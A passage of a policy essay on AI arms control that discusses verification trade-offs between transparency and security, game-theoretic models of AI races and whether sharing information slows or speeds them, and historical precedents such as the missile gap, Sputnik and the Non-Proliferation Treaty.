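Suppose a state gains 10 points from an agreement if its rival complies and loses only 3 if the rival cheats, because inspectors would catch the cheating early. If the state sees a 10% chance that the rival will comply, it expects to lose 1.7 points and stays out. If a new leader takes over in the rival country and the estimate rises to 40%, the state still thinks cheating is more likely, but it now expects to gain 2.2 points. If there were no inspections and it lost 12 points when the rival cheated, it would expect to lose 3.2 points even at 40%.

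Vaynman uses the INF Treaty as an example. In September 1987 Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Verification topped their list of unsettled issues. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been discussing Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible. This is compatible with her earlier explanation, that both countries found safer ways to inspect, but it makes it harder to know how much the inspection methods contributed.

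Leaders change far more often than rivals sign agreements, so upheaval alone can't be enough to produce one. It also doesn't explain the US-China agreement of September 2026 very well. Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, but his administration reportedly took up AI talks only in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed both governments.

### What a state could show about its AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will probably look alike and a close inspection could expose other secrets. But AI wasn't among the 24 technologies they studied, and their prediction concerns its military uses. Limits on how developers train the largest models might be easier to check, because that training happens in relatively few large data centres.

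Training resembles nuclear technology in that respect, but its secrets are kept in a different place. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that have no role in national security. An American AI laboratory is a private company, but its computers may hold the model weights and training methods that its government most wants to keep from a rival.

The table applies the trade-off to six facts that a state might want to prove.

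| Fact to prove | What it shows about restraint | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| No training run at a declared site exceeded an agreed size | The state kept to the limit at that site | Little, if a device reports only "yes" or "no" |
| The exact number of chips at each site | The state kept to a limit on computing power | Its capacity, and which sites to attack |
| A model lacks a banned ability | The developer kept to the ban, if the test was good | Where the state is behind |
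| A developer didn't use a banned training method | The developer kept to the ban | How it does train its models |
| A human must approve every nuclear launch | The state kept a promise about human control | How its command system works, and perhaps how to disable it |
| Its AI agents stayed out of hospitals in the rival country | The state kept to a rule about behaviour | Little, because the hospitals have their own logs |

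A limit on the size of training runs most resembles the naval treaties, because a state can show that it complied without revealing how good its models are. This is harder with a ban on dangerous abilities, because the test results measure the strength or weakness that the state wants to hide. A state that is behind may be as reluctant to reveal its weakness as Britain was to show its empty stores.

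Promises about human control of nuclear weapons are probably the hardest to check. Biden and Xi made one in 2024, but neither country could safely let the other inspect its command system. The promise may still be useful if neither country has much reason to break it.

Detection must also leave the watcher time to respond. In the numerical example, even certain detection is not enough if the builder has more than about a 24% chance of finishing before the watcher can respond. Training a large model takes months, so inspectors may have time to notice a forbidden run, but using a finished model for a forbidden purpose could take minutes. A limit on training is therefore more likely to survive than a limit on what a state may do with models it already has.

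AI may also let a watcher learn more from the same material. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* announced a talk by Vaynman on whether AI and other new technologies would make monitoring more dangerous as well as more effective. After the Hugging Face break-in, three reviewers used an AI model to analyse far more text than they could read. A rival could do the same with a long filtered report and find connections that the officials who cleared it had missed.

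States don't have to open every site to inspectors for a deal to work. Coe and Vaynman point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to the bases would have revealed targets for a future attack. An AI agreement could cover commercial data centres and leave out military ones, if a state would find it slow or difficult to move forbidden training to a military site without its rival noticing.

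Where inspections would reveal too much, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of technology. For example, two governments could promise to keep their AI agents out of each other's hospitals, and each could watch its own networks for violations. But a state would learn of a violation only after the damage had started, and it might struggle to prove whose agents were responsible or that anyone had sent them on purpose.

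### Exchanges that limit nothing

The US-China incident channel doesn't limit what either country may build, but some people would still call it arms control. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) use a definition from the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin that covers any military cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Egel and Vaynman's examples include the Open Skies Treaty, which didn't require any country to reduce its forces. They say the treaty's surveillance flights helped the United States respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, even though Russia had been breaking some of the treaty's rules.

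Coe and Vaynman's model applies only partly to these exchanges. The states taking part don't promise to stop building, so there is no secret arming to detect. A state could still break a promise to report incidents, but hiding an accident wouldn't give it a new weapon. The exchange also doesn't need to reach a detection threshold to be useful. A single warning that helps a hospital fix a security flaw has some value even if the sender hides the next incident.

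Exposing too much is still dangerous in an incident channel, and in one way more dangerous than in the model, where the watcher must end the deal to exploit what it has learned. Because both countries are still competing, the receiving state can use a description of weak monitoring to plan a theft and keep receiving notices. The sender can't rely on the threat of ending the exchange unless it discovers the theft.

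The two countries also gain less from the exchange, because it doesn't save either of them the cost of an arms race. Suppose a notice is worth 0.5 points to the sender because it keeps the rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. The sender should be willing to give away 0.3 points of military advantage to send it, but not 0.6. A limit on building that saved each country 5 points could justify much more exposure, provided it also met the security requirement.

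In the model, a state already reveals any information that it would benefit from sharing, with or without a deal. The model therefore leaves out much of the reason for setting up a channel. A government may want to tell its rival that an intrusion was an accident but have no agreed way to do so, or no way to make the claim believable. If the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November limit what either country may build, the two governments will also need a way to detect violations without revealing too much.

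## Does knowing more about a rival slow a race or speed it up?

States that exchange AI reports without agreeing to limit arming still compete, and what they learn about each other can change how fast and how carefully they build. A common view is that a race gets worse when officials can't see a rival's progress, because they plan for the worst. Others argue that seeing a rival's progress makes the race worse, because a laboratory that learns its rival is only a month behind has a reason to skip a month of safety tests.

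The notice in the invented case could slow the race or speed it up. It warns the receiving state of a danger, but it also gives that state's laboratories a foreign model to compare with their own.

### A race in which ignorance is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

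A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when its maximum, µ, is higher, because skipping precautions gains a team at most one point. That point can decide any race if µ is 0.5, but few races if µ is 10.

Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows either team's capability. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains εse/µ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(2e).

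With private information, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams expect to win and so can be careful, which means disasters happen mainly when both teams are weak. With public information, each team knows both capabilities, and the one behind may try to catch up by cutting safety. The leader then has to cut its own safety just enough that overtaking isn't worthwhile. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster.

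| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(2e) | 1 − µ/(2e), or zero if µ is at least 2e |
| Their own capability, x | x/(1 + e) | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ is below 1 + e; otherwise (1 + e)²/(3µ²) |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(3e) if µ is below e; otherwise e/µ − e²/(3µ²) |

These formulas give the following risks for some sample values.

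| µ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues write in their summary that the danger grows as teams learn more about themselves and each other, but they note an exception in the text. Public information is safer than private information when skill matters little and the teams are only moderately hostile, as in the top row.

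Public information looks worse relative to private information as µ rises. A disaster under private information requires both teams to be weak, which becomes about a quarter as likely each time µ doubles. The teams only have to be close for a disaster under public information, and that becomes about half as likely.

Enmity can matter more than information. When µ is 2 and capabilities are public, the risk is 42%. Halving the enmity cuts it to 23%, while making capabilities private instead cuts it only to 33%. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* suggests reducing enmity by sharing the benefits of AI, so that states are less afraid of "losing" a race.

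The teams in this model know exactly how likely each level of capability is, so they never overestimate each other or plan for the worst out of ignorance. The model therefore shows what may go wrong when rivals learn each other's true capabilities, but it leaves out the main argument for sharing that information, which is that it can keep rivals from assuming the worst.

### A race in which luck matters

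In the 2013 model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model but let luck play a part. If one state's score exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and at very high m the higher score almost always wins.

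The table applies their equations to two states that know each other's capabilities and have the maximum enmity, e = 1.

| Decisiveness, m | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Risk of disaster if the states are equally capable | Risk if one is a full point ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% | 14% |

Equally capable states choose a safety level of 2/m, where m measures how decisive the race is, so they take fewer precautions as the race becomes more decisive. A state that is far behind also takes few precautions, but it rarely wins, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing.

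Revealing capabilities can therefore help, when states find out that they are far apart and compete less, or harm, when they find out that they are close and abandon precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where µ is 1.44 and e is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher has a 65% chance of winning. As in the older model, the race is safest if neither state knows even its own capability.

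They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and rise later. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew whether a bigger effort would achieve anything. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take, and it greatly increased its spending.

A report can make a race more decisive. If a rival learns from a summary which method works, it saves search time and becomes more confident that extra effort will produce results. On this model, telling a rival about a laboratory's progress may be safer than telling it about the laboratory's methods.

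Decisiveness may also have risen since 2023, when Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away and warned governments not to act on hype. If developers now expect more chips to produce a better model fairly reliably, the case for revealing exactly how close two rivals are has weakened.

### Sharing technology to stop a race

A leader can also try to persuade a laggard not to race. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Trager and Eoghan Stafford model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology, such as the most powerful AI, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

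An invented example shows why. Suppose coming first is worth 40 points more to each state than coming second. Racing would also gain the laggard 2 points from discoveries, after research costs. If the leader shared its technology, the laggard would gain 14 points and the leader would lose 6.

| Laggard's chance of winning a race | What the laggard expects to gain by racing | What the leader expects to lose in a race | Result |
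|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (small gap) | 20 | 18 | The laggard refuses the deal and races |
| 25% (medium gap) | 12 | 10 | Both accept the deal |
| 5% (large gap) | 4 | 2 | The leader offers nothing and the laggard races |

If the laggard spent more on research than its own discoveries were worth, it might drop out on its own once it fell far enough behind. Lower stakes wouldn't necessarily help. If coming first were worth only 10 points, a laggard with at most an even chance of winning could lower the leader's expected score by no more than 5, so the leader would never give up 6 points to stop it.

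Paying the laggard not to race may not work because the gap would keep growing. Eventually the leader would have nothing to fear and could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money and race while it still had a chance. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

According to *The IAEA Solution*, neither side needs perfect monitoring. A laggard that researched in secret would have to pay for work it could otherwise get free, and an accident might expose it. The leader mainly needs to be able to detect a project large enough to win. The laggard can't see every discovery the leader makes, but the pact could require the leader to share something on fixed dates. This arrangement could still fail if a run of bad luck left the leader with nothing new to share, because the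 laggard might suspect cheating.

These results are preliminary, and the pact would be hard to arrange between the United States and China. It involves sharing technology, which goes well beyond a filtered report and raises the dual-use problem again. One country would also have to accept second place. In the example, widening the lead, as McGuire proposes, would make the laggard more willing to accept a deal but remove the leader's reason to offer one.

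### Missiles, satellites and civilian reactors

Emery-Xu and colleagues test their model on four historical cases, which they sort by the size of the gap between states and by whether capabilities were public.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons: low risk | American and Soviet long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| Public information | The space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

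In the late 1950s, Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States rapidly built its own missiles instead of giving up.

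In 1961 the United States learned that it had overestimated the Soviet missile force. The Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities. But that would have meant admitting weakness, and Britain had refused inspections between the world wars because they would have revealed that it was weak.

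Better intelligence didn't stop the American build-up either. By 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000 of these missiles, over 90% of them after it learned the truth. It may already have ordered some of them, and it had other reasons to want a large arsenal. Even so, correcting a false fear evidently doesn't cancel the programmes that the fear helped to start. The atomic bomb project had followed a similar course. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that the Manhattan Project continued to take unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

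The missile gap supports the view that states plan for the worst when they know little about a rival. But it is only a loose test of the model, because the United States responded by building more missiles, while the states in the model respond by taking fewer precautions.

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shows how disclosure can spur a rival. The United States knew the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American programme a low priority. The Soviet launch in October 1957 changed his mind. American engineers failed to launch a satellite that December and succeeded the following January. From 1964 to 1966, the country spent over 4% of its federal budget on its space agency.

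Unlike Khrushchev's boast, Sputnik could be checked by anyone. Its effect suggests that a convincing demonstration of a lead may provoke a rival that thinks it can catch up. This rule is hard to use for prediction, though. The Soviet lead is considered small partly because the Americans caught up within four months, and nobody knew on the day of the launch that they would.

South Africa's rivals couldn't react in this way because they didn't know how far behind they were. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990. But it isn't obvious which rival would have been close enough to race if it had known.

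The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main precedent for a technology-sharing pact. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues think countries such as Argentina and Brazil saw little point in racing when everyone knew how far ahead the nuclear powers were. They also note that states risked strong retaliation if they broke the treaty, so we can't tell how much knowledge of the gap discouraged racing by itself. The bargain was between the nuclear powers and everyone else, and it didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from racing each other.

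### What different messages do

News of a shared danger is the kind of information most likely to slow both sides. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily but more slowly than the firms can. If the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high they slow down to let safety research catch up, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

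Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 4% a year if they raced and by 2% if they kept to the speed of safety research. Holding back then leaves both better off only if racing carries at least a 2% annual risk of disaster. Credible evidence that the risk is 3% instead of 1% could therefore change what both firms want, even if neither cares about the other. If shared safety research let them grow by 3% without racing, the threshold would fall to 1%. But each might still be tempted to race while its rival held back. Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing.

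A warning may also fail if the recipient is more afraid of losing the race than of the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, news of a large lead should calm a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* partly supports this. In its model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

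Learning who is ahead might make the leader in a race more careful and the laggard less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and those who were ahead chose it less often. This is weak evidence about governments facing a shared disaster, because the finding comes from exploratory analyses and a player's unsafe choices endangered only that player.

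News that rivals are equal is most dangerous when small advantages decide the race. A rival could compare exact test scores with its own, which is a reason to leave them out of an incident report even if they contain no trade secrets. The invented notice describes what the agents did without giving scores. A rival might still guess that it is close behind, but it would be less sure. The exception is when the leader is considering a technology-sharing pact, because it has to believe that the laggard is a real threat before it will agree to one.

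News that one state is holding back slows a race only if its rival would rather hold back too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives an illustrative table in which a state gets 3 points if neither side races and also 3 if it races alone. With those payoffs, learning that the other side is holding back removes the reason to race. If racing alone were worth 5 points, the same news would encourage the state to race ahead. The players in the experiment were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, which suggests that evidence of restraint may slow a race somewhat.

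How quickly information arrives matters, as well as whether it is honest. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. Suppose two firms agree to advance at half speed, but each can hide its progress for six months. A firm that secretly raced would gain a lead of three months of full-speed progress before its rival could respond. If it could hide its progress for only one month, the lead would be about two weeks. Monthly reports on the pace of work inside a laboratory are therefore much more useful than twice-yearly ones.

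A promise to stop soon could even encourage a rival to continue. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which stopping is permanent. No firm in the model goes further than one that keeps believing, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. Such a firm presumably continues because it expects any lead it gains to last once the rival has stopped. A state that wants its restraint to slow a race would do better to show that it has already slowed down.

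### Who reads the report?

All of these models treat a state or firm as a single actor that reads a message and chooses a response. In practice, a report on a foreign AI system goes to many people who want different things from it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders within one government judge uncertainty differently.

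In the missile gap debate, for example, the alarming estimate came from the Air Force, which would operate the new missiles and so had an interest in the Soviet threat looking large. Soviet generals and politicians later split in a similar way over arms inspections. A foreign report can strengthen one side of such a dispute without changing anyone's mind.

Companies may also react differently from their governments. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. They would be more willing to slow down if they also counted the harm to everyone else. A warning that persuades a health ministry might therefore fail to persuade an AI company. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026, some critics saw a risk that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

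If the receiving state learns from a report that its laboratories are almost level with the leader's, its safety officials may see a chance to negotiate as equals. But its largest AI company can use the same report to ask for more chips and fewer rules, and hawks can argue that one more push will win the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

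The releasing state can slightly influence whether the information slows or speeds up a race by choosing who gets what. It can send the agents' internet addresses directly to network defenders, who have little use for a comparison of the two countries' models. It can give the agreed office only what that office needs to decide whether the intrusion was an attack. But it can't control what happens to the information after that, and a minister who wants a bigger AI budget may leak the most frightening sentence.
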